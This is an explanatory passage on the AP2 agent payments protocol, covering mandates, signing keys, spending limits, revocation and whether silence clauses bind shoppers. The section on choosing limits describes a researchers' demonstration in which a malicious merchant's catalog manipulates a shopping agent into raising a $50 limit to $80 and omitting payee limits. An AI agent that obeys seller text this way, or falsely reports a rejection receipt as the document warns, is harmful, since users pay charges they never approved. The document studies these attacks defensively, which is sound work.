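The codes `invalid_credential` and `invalid_mandate` end the attempt. After `unresolved_constraint`, the agent may bring the user back to approve the exact order, and after `mandates_not_supported`, it may fall back to a checkout without an agent. This fallback is safe against silence clauses if it leads to a page where the user must act, but not if it leads to a charge on her stored card.

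There is no code for a mandate that never arrived. Each receipt identifies a mandate by its hash, so without a mandate, a receipt has nothing to refer to. When the coffee agent stays silent, the payment fails, but the user gets no signed record of the failure. If the roaster later claims that the user agreed, she has to rely on other records to show that nobody approved the $18 order.

The rule about unknown constraints applies to open mandates, since a user who approves the exact order does not need constraints. AP2 lets anyone define a new type of constraint by giving it a name, a data format and a method of evaluation. Suppose the roaster defines one that lets the price follow its latest notice, and persuades the user to sign an open mandate that contains it and no maximum amount. A wallet that does not recognize this constraint must treat it as failed rather than skip it. The same rule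 delays the use of helpful new constraints, such as "no more than last month's price", which would also fail until wallets and merchants added support for them.

### When the merchant does not answer

AP2 does not treat the merchant's silence as a rejection either. Suppose an agent authorized to buy one bag of coffee while the user is away sends its mandates to a roaster and hears nothing. If it took the silence for a refusal and ordered from another store, the roaster might fill the first order later, and the user would pay for two bags. The specification therefore forbids the agent to present another open mandate until it receives a rejection receipt for the previous one.

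The rule covers open mandates because they let an agent sign repeatedly without the user. A user who is present would have to approve a second order herself and might remember the first. The specification also requires the agent's software to protect the receipts from the LLM, which might otherwise, through error or manipulation, report a rejection that never happened and start buying again.

The specification sets no time after which an agent may treat a mandate without a receipt as rejected, so a merchant whose server has failed can hold up the purchase. It recommends giving open mandates the shortest expiry that lets the agent finish its task. This should limit the delay, because the user can sign a new mandate once the old one expires. An agent that treated a missing receipt as a refusal after 48 hours would repeat the roaster's mistake of taking silence for an answer.

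### Whose key signs

A signature's value as proof of consent depends on who controls the key. AP2 describes two ways to arrange this.

Under the user credential model, an issuer that merchants and wallets trust, perhaps a bank, gives the user a digital credential in advance. A wallet app on her phone can hold the credential and its private key. Before the agent buys something, it sends the draft mandates to the app, which displays them and signs them once she approves. Merchants need to trust only the issuer, and the user can use several agents with one credential.

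Under the trusted agent provider model, the company that supplies the agent runs the signing screen, obtains the user's approval and signs with its own key. The user needs no credential. This is simpler to set up, but every merchant and wallet must decide separately whether to trust each agent company. The specification requires the company to keep its key out of the agent's reach except through the trusted surface. If the LLM could call the signing function directly, a convincing email might be enough to produce a mandate for $18.

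The choice of model has little effect on an honest purchase, but it affects what the user can prove. AP2's documentation describes mandates as non-repudiable, meaning that the signer cannot plausibly deny having signed. If the agent company signs, a mandate seems to prove only that the company vouched for the user's approval. The user could still deny having approved an $18 order that the company signed, but to prove that she approved only $10, she would also have to rely on the company's word and records.

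Both models assume that the user sees what she is signing. In the documentation's example request to a wallet, the agent sends the text for the confirmation screen separately from the contents of the mandates. A wallet that displayed the text without comparing it with the mandates could show $10 and sign for $18. Aviv and colleagues therefore make faithful display one of their security requirements. They catalog 48 threats to AP2 v0.2 and rate eight as high-risk in at least one of the five system designs they studied. They conclude that valid signatures do not ensure that a purchase reflects the user's intent if someone manipulated the information that went into it before she signed.

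Even an accurate screen is of little use if the user does not read it. Suppose the agent does open the roaster's notice and prepares an $18 order. The user then has a last chance to notice the price on the trusted surface, but she may approve the order as hastily as Kadaboina's customers accepted their terms. Frequent requests could make this worse. Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents* reports that Ryan Galluzzo of NIST, the US standards agency, warned against "consent exhaustion" at the FIDO Alliance's Authenticate 2026 conference.

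### When the seller runs the signing screen

One company may play several AP2 roles, or all five. It then takes on the duties of each role, but no other company checks how it performs them.

If the roaster is only the merchant, it needs a wallet and a payment processor to take the user's money, and each should refuse without a valid mandate. The user has less protection if the roaster also acts as her credential provider. The AP2 documentation allows this, citing a merchant's own store of payment methods as an example. The roaster would then be responsible for checking both the Checkout Mandate and the Payment Mandate. An independent processor could still refuse the charge, but some merchants also process their own payments.

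The greatest danger is a seller that also controls the trusted surface. A large online marketplace might sell coffee, supply the shopping agent and show the signing screen in its own app. Under the trusted agent provider model, the marketplace's key signs the mandates. Its terms could count 48 hours of silence as approval, and its server could sign the $18 mandates on Sunday evening. The hashes would match and the signatures would be valid, so even an independent wallet that trusted the marketplace's key would release the payment.

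Signing this way would break the specification, which requires the trusted surface to obtain informed consent first. But a wallet could not detect the breach from the mandate, because the required fields contain no evidence of how the user consented. The Payment Mandate has an optional field for risk signals, which might include such evidence, but the marketplace would fill it in. This scenario is an inference from the rules about roles and keys, and there appears to be no report of a seller doing it.

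A stranger could not easily do what the marketplace does. Anyone can generate a key and sign an $18 mandate, but a wallet should reject a mandate from a signer it doesn't trust. The risk therefore comes mainly from companies that users and wallets already trust.

Someone judging an AP2 system should find out who runs the trusted surface, whose key signs the mandates, and whether the wallet or the processor is independent of the seller. The user credential model offers better protection if the user's phone holds the key in hardware that the seller does not control and requires a fingerprint for every signature. The seller's server could then prepare any number of $18 mandates but could not sign them.

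### From version 0.1 to the FIDO Alliance

Google announced AP2 in September 2025 with the support of more than 60 other companies, according to IBM's *AI gets a wallet*. Mehrotra (2025) explains in *Agent Payments Protocol*, written for PayPal's developers, that in version 0.1 both the merchant and the user signed the Cart Mandate. A missed deadline could not produce a Cart Mandate, and the same is true of the current Checkout Mandate.

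Version 0.2 gives the Payment Mandate a larger role. This matters a good deal to a user who stays silent, because a party other than the merchant now has a clear duty to stop the purchase.

Version 0.2 was also a response to security studies that found someone could reuse a version 0.1 mandate, or attach it to a different transaction, without detection. Aviv and colleagues credit the new version with defenses against such reuse.

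Google released version 0.2 of AP2 in April 2026 and presented purchases in the user's absence as its main addition, although version 0.1's Intent Mandate had already provided for them in outline. At the same time, Google gave the protocol to the FIDO Alliance, the industry association behind passkeys. FIDO Alliance (2026) announced on April 28 that its payments working group would review and further develop AP2. That group has chairs from Mastercard and Visa, and a new working group on how agents authenticate themselves has chairs from CVS Health, Google and OpenAI.

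The payments group also received Verifiable Intent, a framework that Mastercard developed with Google to record what a user has authorized. Kaushik, FIDO's chief technology officer, describes it as complementary to AP2, which standardizes how the parties define and communicate consent. Verifiable Intent standardizes how they represent and verify that consent as evidence.

FIDO thus received AP2 as a basis for further work, not as a finished standard. The Paypers' *Google donates the Agent Payments Protocol to FIDO Alliance* points out that 0.2 is a pre-release version number. Designers should therefore expect the mandate format to change. Each mandate includes its type and format version, and the software that checks it must match both exactly. A wallet that supports only the current format will reject a mandate in a later one.

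### Adoption in late 2026

Few shoppers can rely on AP2 mandates yet. Aviv and colleagues had to build their own system to test because no complete public deployment was available in 2026. The official AP2 samples use mock payment providers. According to the documentation, the protocol is expected to become critical only when users begin delegating purchases to agents "in the near future". Mehrotra described ways PayPal could use AP2, not services its customers already had.

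Payment companies have begun live trials of related technology. In one, an AI agent bought a cup of coffee following instructions the customer had given in advance. The Paypers' *Mastercard, Antom test AI agent payments* reports that the purchase used Mastercard's Agent Pay and Verifiable Intent. The trial shows that a payment network can handle a record of the customer's authorization, but it is not evidence that AP2's own checks work in a live store.

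Volumes are still small. On Mastercard's earnings call for the third quarter of 2026, chief executive Michael Miebach said the market was in its "early days". He added that the numbers were not yet significant overall but were growing every week, according to The Paypers' *Mastercard and OpenAI sign agentic commerce partnership*. Visa is still helping merchants and payment processors prepare. It announced on November 18 that it had opened its testing program to them, with more than 140 participants at launch and others due to join during 2027, according to Business News This Week's *Visa Advances Global Agentic Commerce*.

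Other payment companies are designing their own records of consent. American Express published a framework called Intent Intelligence on October 13, 2026, though it had no live integrations at the time. ABC Money's *Amex sets out how AI shopping agents should prove what customers asked* (2026) explains that the customer first approves instructions, such as the merchant and the maximum budget. The system then generates a proof-of-intent token and uses it to obtain a payment credential for the agent. A customer who approved nothing would have no token, so silence should not produce a payment there either. PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026) reports that EMVCo, which manages technical specifications for card payments worldwide, is also developing a way for the parties to a card payment to see what a consumer authorized.

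A wallet that supports AP2 will therefore meet many merchants that use another scheme or none.

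## Setting limits for purchases made while the user is away

A user who wants coffee every month may not want to approve every order. AP2 lets her sign an open mandate once, with limits such as a maximum price, and leave the later orders to her agent. The roaster still cannot treat her silence as a signature. But an agent that signs every order within her limits may sign an $18 order on the roaster's terms, so her protection depends on the limits she chose.

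### How the agent gets authority to sign

In AP2, this is the "human not present" mode. The agent first repeats back what it thinks the user wants, such as one bag a month from this roaster, and drafts an open Checkout Mandate and an open Payment Mandate. The user approves both on the trusted surface and can then leave.

Each open mandate contains the agent's public key in its `cnf` (confirmation) field, and the agent's software holds the matching private key. When the next bag is due, the roaster signs an order as usual. The agent then writes two closed mandates for that order and signs them with that private key. It sends the open and closed Payment Mandates to the wallet and the open and closed Checkout Mandates to the roaster. Each recipient checks that it trusts the signature on the open mandate, that the key in the `cnf` field verifies the signature on the closed one, and that the purchase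 fits the limits.

A thief who copies the open mandate cannot use it without the agent's private key. Each closed mandate also contains a hash of the open mandate that authorized it, so nobody can later pair it with a looser one. But the agent chooses which open mandate to use, and AP2 leaves developers to decide how it chooses. If the user has also signed a grocery mandate for up to $50 with no list of permitted sellers, the agent could buy the $18 coffee under that mandate, even if the coffee mandate has a $10 limit. The specification does not cover this case, but a designer can avoid it by listing the permitted sellers and products in every open mandate.

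Limits in version 0.1 could be much vaguer. AEX, a marketplace platform for AI agents, gives a sample Intent Mandate for concert tickets "under $500, close to stage". Software cannot reliably check a phrase like that. Version 0.2 replaces such descriptions with constraints that ordinary code can check.

### The limits a user can set

The settings below would suit a year of coffee at $10 a month. AP2's *Payment Mandate* defines the limits on payment, and a companion page defines the limits on the order.

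| Limit | Setting for the coffee | Who checks it | What it stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted merchants and payees | This roaster only | Roaster and wallet | An order from another seller |
| Line items | One bag, by product ID | Roaster | A different product or an extra item |
| Amount range | At most $10 per payment | Wallet | A higher price |
| Recurrence | Monthly, at most 12 times | Wallet | A second payment in the same month |
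| Budget | $120 in total | Wallet | Spending above the year's total |
| Execution date | From the first planned payment to the last | Wallet | A payment outside those dates |
| Expiry | Just after the last payment | Roaster and wallet | Any later use of the mandate |

The line-item limit may not catch a price increase, because it lists product IDs and quantities but no prices. The order fails the check if the roaster's $18 plan has a new product ID, but passes if the roaster keeps the old ID and changes only the price. In that case, the wallet has to catch the increase.

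The roaster does not need to see the price limit, because the agent sends the Payment Mandates to the wallet rather than to the roaster. This helps the user, since a roaster that knew of a $20 limit could charge $20. But the processor also checks the Payment Mandates, so a roaster that processes its own payments could still learn the limit.

A seller can also treat silence as agreement to more frequent deliveries. Suppose the roaster writes that it will ship every two weeks unless the agent declines. At $10 a bag, the user would pay $260 a year instead of $120, though each payment would still be within a $10 limit. A monthly recurrence limit would stop the extra payments.

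Recurrence and budget limits require the wallet to keep a record of earlier payments. If the user switches wallets, the new one may start counting from zero. Subscription Insider's *AI Agents Raise a New Question* reports that EMVCo has drafted a proposal called Intent Services for this kind of problem. The service would give payment companies a common place to register and check consumers' instructions over time.

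The wording of the recurrence limit can also be misread. A payment passes if the maximum number of occurrences is "greater than or equal to the current occurrences". If the wallet counts only earlier payments, a limit of 12 allows a 13th, though a $120 budget would stop it. The monthly interval runs from the last time the agent presented the mandate, and a failed attempt might count. A wallet that refused $18 on June 1 might therefore also refuse a corrected order for $10 on June 2.

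Designers should also check the units. AP2 defines the maximum amount as a whole number of cents, but its example gives the amount as 100.50. A developer who follows the example and writes 10.00 for a $10 limit might get a limit of 10 cents, which would block almost every payment. It would be more dangerous for a wallet to read 1000 cents as dollars, because it would then allow payments of up to $1,000 instead of $10. AP2's definition of the budget gives no unit.

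Mastercard's Verifiable Intent framework has much the same list of limits. An individual contributor's draft submitted to the IETF, an internet standards body, lists limits on merchants, line items, payees, amounts, budgets and recurrence. Either system would need a custom constraint to limit the seller's contract terms.

### A price rise in month four

Suppose the user has authorized 12 monthly payments of up to $20 each, and the roaster's $18 price takes effect in month four. The agent never opened the notice. It requests the usual bag on schedule, and the roaster returns a signed order for $18. The agent's software signs because $18 is below the $20 limit.

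The user pays $10 for three months and $18 for the other nine, or $192 in total, instead of the $120 she expected. Other limits would have changed the result:

| Limits | First payment that fails | Total paid | Bags | Paid above the old price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $20 per payment, no budget | None | $192 | 12 | $72 |
| $20 per payment, expiring after month 6 | Month 7 | $84 | 6 | $24 |
| $20 per payment, $120 budget | Month 9 | $120 | 8 | $40 |
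| $10 per payment | Month 4 | $30 | 3 | $0 |

The wallet checks only the running total, so a $120 budget doesn't hold the price at $10, even though it equals 12 payments of $10. The total is $30 after month three and, with payments now at $18, reaches $120 after month eight. The wallet refuses the payment for month nine, which would bring the total to $138, but by then the user has spent her whole coffee budget on eight bags.

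The $10 limit stops the first payment at the new price. The user gets no coffee in month four unless she approves the increase or the roaster restores the old price, but she pays nothing she did not agree to.

The loose limit weakens her legal position too. If the agent had stayed silent, the roaster would have had to argue that silence was acceptance. Now it has a closed Checkout Mandate for the $18 order, signed with a key that the user authorized. Programs can form contracts under US law, so a court could well treat the signed mandate as acceptance by an act. The user could answer that she authorized payments of up to $20 but did not agree to whatever price the roaster chose. That argument is reasonable, but it is harder to make than the argument that she never answered an email.

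The budget leaves her with a similar problem. The wallet stops paying after month eight, but the roaster can keep shipping and claim $72 for the last four months. The roaster can also point to five $18 orders that the agent signed. With the $10 limit, the agent would have signed no order above $10.

### Choosing the limit

Before the user signs, a designer can calculate the most that a price increase could cost. If the agreed price is *p*, the limit per payment is *L* and *n* payments remain, the seller can collect at most *n*(*L* − *p*) extra. With an agreed price of $10 and nine payments left, that is $90 under a $20 limit and $18 under a $12 limit. The trusted surface could show this figure beside the limit, since many people will not calculate it themselves.

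A limit that exactly equals the price can also block orders for harmless reasons. The wallet compares the limit with the full payment, so if the $10 price excludes 80 cents of tax, a $10 limit blocks even the first order. The limit should cover the usual total, including tax and delivery, plus only as much extra as the user would accept without being asked.

Some users will prefer to set the limit as a percentage. Subscription Insider gives the example of telling an agent to renew software subscriptions unless the price rises more than 10 percent. That instruction does not specify which price the 10 percent applies to. If it is the price the user originally signed for, the coffee can never cost more than $11. If it is the last price paid, the roaster could raise the price by 10 percent every month from month four and reach $19.49 in month ten without ever exceeding the limit. The percentage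 should therefore always refer to the original price.

A designer can also fix the exact price. An open Payment Mandate may include any field of the closed one, and the wallet must then check that the value has not changed. If the open mandate contains a payment amount of exactly $10, payments of $18 and $9 both fail. A maximum of $10 would allow the $9 payment.

In MPP, another payment protocol, the buyer authorizes a fixed amount for recurring payments, which the seller can collect at most once per billing period, according to MPP's *Subscription*. A price increase to $18 should therefore require a new authorization. This is less flexible than an AP2 mandate with a range, but a careless user or agent has fewer ways to set it up badly.

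Even a well-chosen limit may not make it into the mandate, because the agent drafts the mandate and a seller can influence the agent. In a demonstration by Aviv and colleagues, a user asks an agent to buy a camera for no more than $50. A malicious merchant's catalog claims that the purchase may require up to $80 of "authorization headroom". The merchant's price tool then returns a range of $50 to $80 and names no payee. The agent copies the range into the open Payment Mandate and leaves out the limit on payees.

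A second program in the agent should have detected that the draft exceeded the user's limit, but an earlier change to its instructions had made it accept such differences when the merchant gave a reason. The trusted surface showed an expected price of $50 and described the $80 as headroom, and the user signed. The merchant then charged $80 for the same camera. The attack ran on the researchers' own test system and required several weaknesses at once, so it does not show how often real agents would fail. But a roaster could easily try the first step by advising agents to "allow up to $20 to avoid interruptions".

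To prevent this, Aviv and colleagues recommend that the trusted surface show the exact maximum, point out a missing payee limit, and reject a maximum above the one the user stated. The agent may learn a price from a seller's message, but the message should never be a reason to raise the limit.

### When the agent should ask the user

An agent can ask the user about an order after the wallet or merchant rejects it, or before it signs anything.

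When an order exceeds the user's limit, the result depends on the error code. After `unresolved_constraint`, the agent can bring the user back to approve the order, while `invalid_mandate` ends the attempt. AP2's definitions leave it unclear which code a wallet should return when it can interpret a $10 limit and the order is for $18. An agent that brings the user back only after `unresolved_constraint` might let the purchase fail without explanation, so it should tell her about any rejection that involves her limits.

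A merchant may also ask the user to confirm if it is unsure it can supply what she wants. The user should not rely on this to catch the price rise, because the roaster benefits if the agent signs without asking her.

It is safer to ask the user before signing. AP2 suggests that deterministic code check each closed mandate before the agent's key signs it. That code could also compare each order with the last one the user approved and stop if the price, product, quantity or delivery interval had changed. In month four, it would ask her about the $18 order because the last one she approved was for $10, even if the limit were $20. However, the wallet cannot verify that the agent's software applies this rule. If the software has a fault, the limits in the mandate are still the user's main protection, so they should be tight as well.

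Version 0.1 had a setting with a similar purpose. The sample from AEX includes a field for whether the user must confirm the cart, set to "false". The standard constraints in version 0.2 include no such field. A user who wants to confirm every order can avoid signing an open mandate, but one who wants to confirm only changes needs a rule in the agent's software or a custom constraint.

If the user doesn't answer the agent's question either, the agent should not buy. A message such as "I'll accept the new price on Sunday unless you object" would make her silence count as agreement, just as a seller's silence-means-agreement clause does. The agent can remind her and decline the roaster's offer in the meantime, but an $18 payment should go through only if she approves it.

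If she approves, the trusted surface signs closed mandates for that order only. The open mandate keeps its $10 limit, so the agent will have to ask again in month five. To avoid this, she can sign a new open mandate with a higher limit, and the agent should then stop using the old one.

### Expiry and withdrawal

An open mandate has no built-in lifetime, and its expiry field is optional. The sample mandates in AP2 last one hour, which is long enough to buy a pair of shoes but too short for a subscription. A single mandate for 12 monthly payments must stay valid for at least 11 months after the first payment.

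A shorter mandate limits how long an unnoticed increase can continue. If the user signs a new one every three months, she makes at most three payments at $18, an extra $24 in total, before she sees a signing screen again. But an open mandate states a maximum rather than the current price, so a user who renews a $20 limit might still not learn that her coffee now costs $18. The agent's software should therefore show the last amount paid beside the new limit.

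Notifications can help between renewals, and AP2 encourages agents to send them even for purchases the agents make on their own. If the user reads a notice of the $18 payment in month four and stops the agent, the increase costs her $8 instead of $72.

Stopping the agent may be difficult because version 0.2 defines no procedure for revoking an open mandate. Wallets and merchants have no list of withdrawn mandates to check, and none of the four error codes means that the user has withdrawn one. The specification recommends that the agent provide a way to manage active mandates. It also suggests that a separate trusted surface might do the same, but leaves the details of that surface out of scope.

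Telling the agent in chat to stop buying coffee may therefore not be enough. The language model might forget the instruction or follow a later email instead, while the mandate remains valid. Three measures would be more reliable, although AP2 requires none of them:

- The agent's software can delete the open mandate and destroy the private key that goes with it. Without that key, nobody can sign another closed mandate under it. A separate key for each mandate would let the user cancel the coffee without cancelling everything else.
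- The wallet can keep its own list of withdrawn mandates and refuse to release payment tokens for them. This works even if the agent has a fault or the user no longer trusts the company that runs it.
- The user can let the mandate expire, which needs no cooperation from anyone but could take months.

None of these measures reverses a payment that has already gone through, and a token the wallet released a minute earlier may still work. Withdrawing a mandate ends the agent's authority to pay but does not cancel the subscription, so the user's contract with the roaster continues until she ends it under its terms.

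### Whether one mandate can cover 12 orders

The coffee example depends on the agent being able to use the same open mandate every month. AP2's recurrence limit is meant for this, but other rules in version 0.2 seem to conflict with it.

The first is the requirement to wait for a rejection receipt before presenting another open mandate. In month one the roaster accepts the order, so no rejection receipt arrives. Read literally, the rule would prevent the agent from ordering in month two. Its stated purpose is to stop an agent from approving several orders with the same open mandate, but a subscription needs the agent to do that.

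The line-item limit also prevents a mandate for 12 bags from covering 12 monthly orders of one bag. According to AP2, its method of checking line items does not support splitting an open Checkout Mandate across several orders, because nobody has yet settled how to prevent duplicates. A mandate for one bag would match each monthly order, but the Checkout Mandate has no recurrence limit to show that the roaster may accept it 12 times.

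Signing a new open Checkout Mandate each month does not solve this, since the open Payment Mandate must include the hash of its Checkout Mandate. A new Checkout Mandate has a different hash, so the year-long Payment Mandate would no longer match it.

Other passages support a looser reading. The section on double spending forbids only "overlapping" closed mandates, and June's order arguably does not overlap with May's. The documentation also says that a success receipt "often" prevents an agent from using the mandate again, implying that sometimes it does not. Aviv and colleagues share this looser reading, in which an open mandate may authorize several closed ones if its recurrence and budget limits allow it and the totals stay within bounds. The drafters probably intended this, but a wallet or merchant that follows the stricter wording could still reject the second order.

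A designer who cannot confirm how every party reads these rules could avoid using the recurrence limit. AP2 allows an agent to request several mandates in one approval, so the user could sign 12 pairs of open mandates at the start. Each pair would cover one bag at no more than $10, with its own payment dates and expiry. The total could not exceed $120, and no wallet would have to count earlier payments. The rule about rejection receipts might forbid even this if read literally, because it refers to "any subsequent" open mandates, but separate mandates are consistent with its stated purpose. If a wallet rejected them anyway, the user would have to come back to approve each month's coffee herself.

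## Checking what else the buyer agrees to by signing

A limit on price doesn't limit the other terms of an order. Suppose every order the roaster signs links to its standard terms, which say that a customer accepts a new price unless she rejects it within 48 hours of being notified. The user approves a $10 bag on her trusted surface. Months later the roaster announces a price of $18, her agent does not reply, and the roaster presents her mandate as evidence that she agreed. The signature is valid, the hash matches the $10 order, and that order links to the terms containing the silence clause.

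This is the strongest objection to mandates as a defense, because here the mandate helps the seller. The wallet still refuses to pay $18, since no mandate covers that amount. But the roaster can now argue that the user agreed in advance to treat silence as acceptance, and offer her signature as proof.

### The links in AP2's sample order

AP2's documentation shows a sample order for a pair of $199 sneakers, both in a readable version and in the encoded version that a merchant would sign. Anyone can decode the second version with a free tool because it isn't encrypted.

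The readable version mentions standard shipping and 30-day returns but has no links. The encoded version leaves out both policies and links to a privacy policy and terms of service. A developer who looked only at the readable version would not know that the buyer's signature covers a reference to the merchant's terms.

Both links are also malformed. They begin with "https://https//", so a browser would look for a server named "https" and find nothing. This is only sample data, but a real merchant could make the same mistake and end up with a valid signature on a link to terms that nobody could open.

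Even when the link works, the hash covers only the address of the terms page, not the text on it. If the roaster adds the 48-hour clause the day after the user signs, the address and the hash stay the same, so neither side can use the mandate to prove whether the clause was there when she signed. The party relying on a term normally has to prove it, but the roaster runs the web server and may have a record of every version, while the user has only what her agent saved.

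The buyer may never see the link. In AP2's example of a wallet request, the confirmation screen lists the product, quantity, price and total. The trusted surface must display the mandates' contents, but AP2 has no rule about documents that the order only links to.

A user who is away has even less chance to see the terms, because she signs her open mandates before the roaster has created an order, when there is no link to show her. The agent later signs the order, including its links, with its own key. None of AP2's standard limits covers the seller's terms.

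### How the Universal Commerce Protocol treats terms

When a purchase uses both AP2 and UCP, the signed order must be UCP's checkout object. UCP's *Schema Reference* (2026) requires this object to have a field for links, such as the privacy policy and terms of service, and describes the field as "Mandatory for legal compliance". The buyer's platform is supposed to display the links. UCP's *Checkout Capability* has the same requirement, but several of its example orders leave the field empty.

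Each link consists of a type, an address and an optional title, with no version number or hash. UCP lists five suggested types, including terms of service and refund policy, and businesses can invent others. A platform that does not recognize a type may show the link's title or leave the link out. A roaster could therefore put its silence clause in a document under a type it invented, and the platform could omit the link without breaking the standard.

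The roaster could also put the clause in the order itself, either in a warning message or in a policy entry, which UCP provides for matters such as returns and warranties. The hash would then cover the words of the clause.

| Where the roaster puts the clause | Does the hash fix the wording? | Must the platform show it? |
|---|---|---|
| On a page behind a terms-of-service link | No, only the address | The link, but not the clause |
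| On a page behind a link of the roaster's own type | No, only the address | No |
| In a policy entry | Yes | No, unless a warning accompanies it |
| In an ordinary warning | Yes | Yes, but the buyer may be able to dismiss it |
| In a "disclosure" warning | Yes | Yes, and the platform may not hide it |

A disclosure warning gives the buyer the best chance of noticing the clause. If the warning concerns a particular product, the platform must show it next to that product. A platform that cannot do so must send the buyer to the seller's checkout page. Amazon tells businesses that sell through Alexa+, its AI assistant, to use disclosure warnings for legal notices, including subscription terms.

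However, UCP lets the business decide which disclosures apply, so a roaster that wants to hide its silence clause can leave the warning out. A disclosure alone also does not require the buyer to acknowledge anything. The business can ask for a separate review, but UCP does not require one for this kind of clause.

### When a link binds a person

US courts ask whether a buyer had fair notice of online terms and did something that showed agreement. In *Berman v. Freedom Financial Network* (2022), the Ninth Circuit considered websites that offered rewards to visitors who entered their details. A line of small gray type near the "continue" button mentioned terms and conditions. When two visitors sued over unwanted marketing calls, the companies tried to use those terms to force the dispute into arbitration.

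The court refused because the gray text was too easy to miss and the pages gave no notice that pressing the button meant accepting the terms. If a customer does not actually know of the terms, a website must give reasonably conspicuous notice of them, and the customer must then act in a way that unambiguously shows assent.

*Chabolla v. ClassPass* (2025) applied the same test to a subscription. Chabolla had signed up for a trial of the company's fitness classes and later sued over charges that resumed after a pandemic break. One screen stated that she agreed to the terms by "signing up", but its button was labeled "Continue". Another mentioned the terms above a button labeled "Redeem now". A divided Ninth Circuit held that she had not clearly agreed. In *Keebaugh v. Warner Bros.* (2024), by contrast, the court held mobile game players to the game's terms because a notice stated that tapping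 "Play" meant agreeing to them.

On this reasoning, the screen in AP2's example would probably not bind the user to the roaster's terms. She confirms her purchase details on a screen that does not mention terms, so her fingerprint shows only that she approved a $10 bag. A court could still hold her to terms she accepted earlier, perhaps when she opened her account, but the roaster would have to prove that agreement separately.

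Suppose a wallet company tries to keep its users better informed by adding the line "By approving, you accept the seller's terms", with a bright blue link. The line supplies the notice and the unambiguous act that the roaster needs. A screen that displays the terms without letting the user refuse them may therefore leave her worse off than one that never mentions them.

A particular clause may not bind a customer even if the rest of the standard terms do. Under section 211 of the Restatement (Second) of Contracts, a term is not part of the contract if the seller had reason to believe that the customer would not have agreed if she had known about it. A user could argue that someone who requires a signature for every payment would obviously not accept price increases by silence. The European unfair-terms rules that limit automatic renewal could also apply. A business buyer such as a café has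 fewer of these protections, and courts more readily hold it to documents that its contract clearly refers to.

### When an agent accepts the terms

No court appears to have decided whether an LLM agent binds its user to linked terms by completing an order. Older cases about simpler software give partial guidance. In *Register.com v. Verio* (2004), Verio's program queried Register.com's database of internet domain owners every day. Each answer came with terms restricting the use of the data. Verio had never clicked to accept the terms, but the Second Circuit held it to them because it knew of them and kept taking the data.

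That decision helps the roaster less than it may appear to, because people at Verio knew the terms, while the coffee user may never have heard of the roaster's. The roaster would need a court to treat her as knowing the terms because her software received them. The usual rule that a principal is treated as knowing what an agent knows does not apply directly, since a program is not a legal agent.

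In *Algorithmic Contracts* (2017), Lauren Henry Scholz proposed that courts treat certain algorithms as constructive agents of the companies that use them. If courts extended this idea to shopping agents, a user might be held to terms her agent had read. But she could argue that she hadn't authorized the agent to accept a silence clause.

It is also unclear what counts as conspicuous to software. Small gray type makes no difference to a program that receives the order as data, so the roaster could argue that a field labeled `terms_of_service` is the clearest possible notice. The user could answer that *Berman* protects people, and that she saw no notice. If courts accepted the roaster's argument, people would lose protection by shopping through agents instead of web pages, even under the same terms.

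If the agent opens the terms, logs a summary that mentions the silence clause and buys anyway, the roaster may be able to use the log as evidence of notice, even though the user had no chance to object. An agent that reads terms should therefore reject any clause its user has not approved or ask her about it before signing.

### Adding a hash of the terms

One possible response is to put a hash of the terms in the signed order. Legal Context Protocol's *UCP Integration*, an undated proposal that is not part of UCP, would do this with an extension. At the first level, an agent can find the terms through UCP's existing links. The next level adds the hash and details of how and where the parties would resolve a dispute. According to the proposal, systems cannot exchange this information reliably until UCP registers the extension.

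If the order included a hash of the terms, the coffee agent would download the terms, compute their hash and check that it matched the one in the order before signing. If the roaster later produced a version with an added 48-hour clause, its hash would differ from the one in the order. The agent should also keep the file, because nobody can recover the text from the hash.

Hashing the terms works well only if they are a fixed file. A web page that displays today's date would have a new hash every day. Terms also tend to refer to other documents, and a hash of the main document does not fix the text of a "pricing policy, as updated from time to time". An agent would have to collect and hash every document that the terms incorporate, or refuse terms that incorporate documents without a hash.

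Hashing the terms protects the user against later changes to the text but not against a bad clause that was there from the start. If the silence clause was in the file when she signed, the hash also gives the roaster excellent evidence that it was there.

### Rejecting terms the user has not approved

To keep out a bad clause, an open mandate could list the terms that the user accepts. This would need a custom constraint. One possible version, invented here for illustration, is:

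```json
{
  "type": "com.example.checkout.approved_terms",
  "allowed_sha256": ["<hash of terms without a silence clause>"]
}
```

The verifier could first list every legal document that the signed order contains or links to, then reject the order if any of them lacks a hash, and finally check that each hash is on the user's list. If the roaster adds a 48-hour clause in month four, the hash changes and the verifier rejects the order, even if the price is still $10.

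The weakness is that the roaster would perform this check. The wallet does not see the order's contents, so it could not enforce the constraint unless it also received a hash of the terms that it could verify. The agent's own software should therefore run the same check in ordinary code before signing with the agent's key.

Adoption would also be difficult, as with any new constraint. If 1 merchant in 20 supported it, the other 19 would have to refuse an unattended purchase. The agent could then bring the user back to approve the exact order, but a closed mandate that she signs directly has no open mandate behind it, so there are no constraints to check. She would lose the protection just when she is most likely to approve quickly. To avoid this, the trusted surface also needs to compare the terms with her list.

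The constraint may serve as evidence even when a merchant ignores it. A roaster that received a list of approved terms would find it harder to claim it believed the user had accepted others. But the roaster might include a clause meant to override the list, which raises a separate conflict over whose terms govern the contract.

### Accepting only standard terms

Most users cannot judge which terms belong on such a list. A consumer group or trade association could publish standard terms for common purchases, without a silence clause, and agents could recognize them by their hash. Software developers can already identify standard open-source licenses by name in a similar way, without rereading them for every program.

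This would save reviewers a lot of work. If 1,000 roasters each write their own terms and revise them twice a year, reviewers have 2,000 documents to read annually, whereas a standard text shared by all of them is one document to read whenever it changes. Details that vary, such as the roaster's address and delivery area, would have to go in separate fields, because adding even a company name to the text would change its hash.

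Requiring standard terms would limit the agent's choice of sellers. Few shops would adopt the terms until many agents demanded them, so an agent that insisted on them too early would find almost nothing to buy. A mistake in the standard text would also affect everyone who relied on it, not just one roaster's customers.

### Showing the silence clause before she signs

The trusted surface could also warn the user about a silence clause, but detecting one would be difficult because AP2 forbids the surface to use an LLM, and ordinary code cannot reliably interpret legal prose. The surface could instead rely on a summary from the shopping agent's model or a declaration from the seller, but a manipulated agent or a seller that wants to hide the clause could omit it.

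A safer arrangement would separate reading the terms from displaying them. An independent reviewer could examine terms in advance, with or without an LLM, and publish a signed list of their hashes with a short warning for each. The trusted surface would only have to look up the hash, and it would label unreviewed terms as unknown. This requires sellers to publish their terms as fixed files and someone to pay for the reviews.

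The screen should give the user a way to refuse the clause, since a warning alone could help the roaster argue that she knew about it. She might be able to buy the coffee under standard terms or choose another seller. If the roaster offers no alternative or exception, she should be able to cancel before signing.

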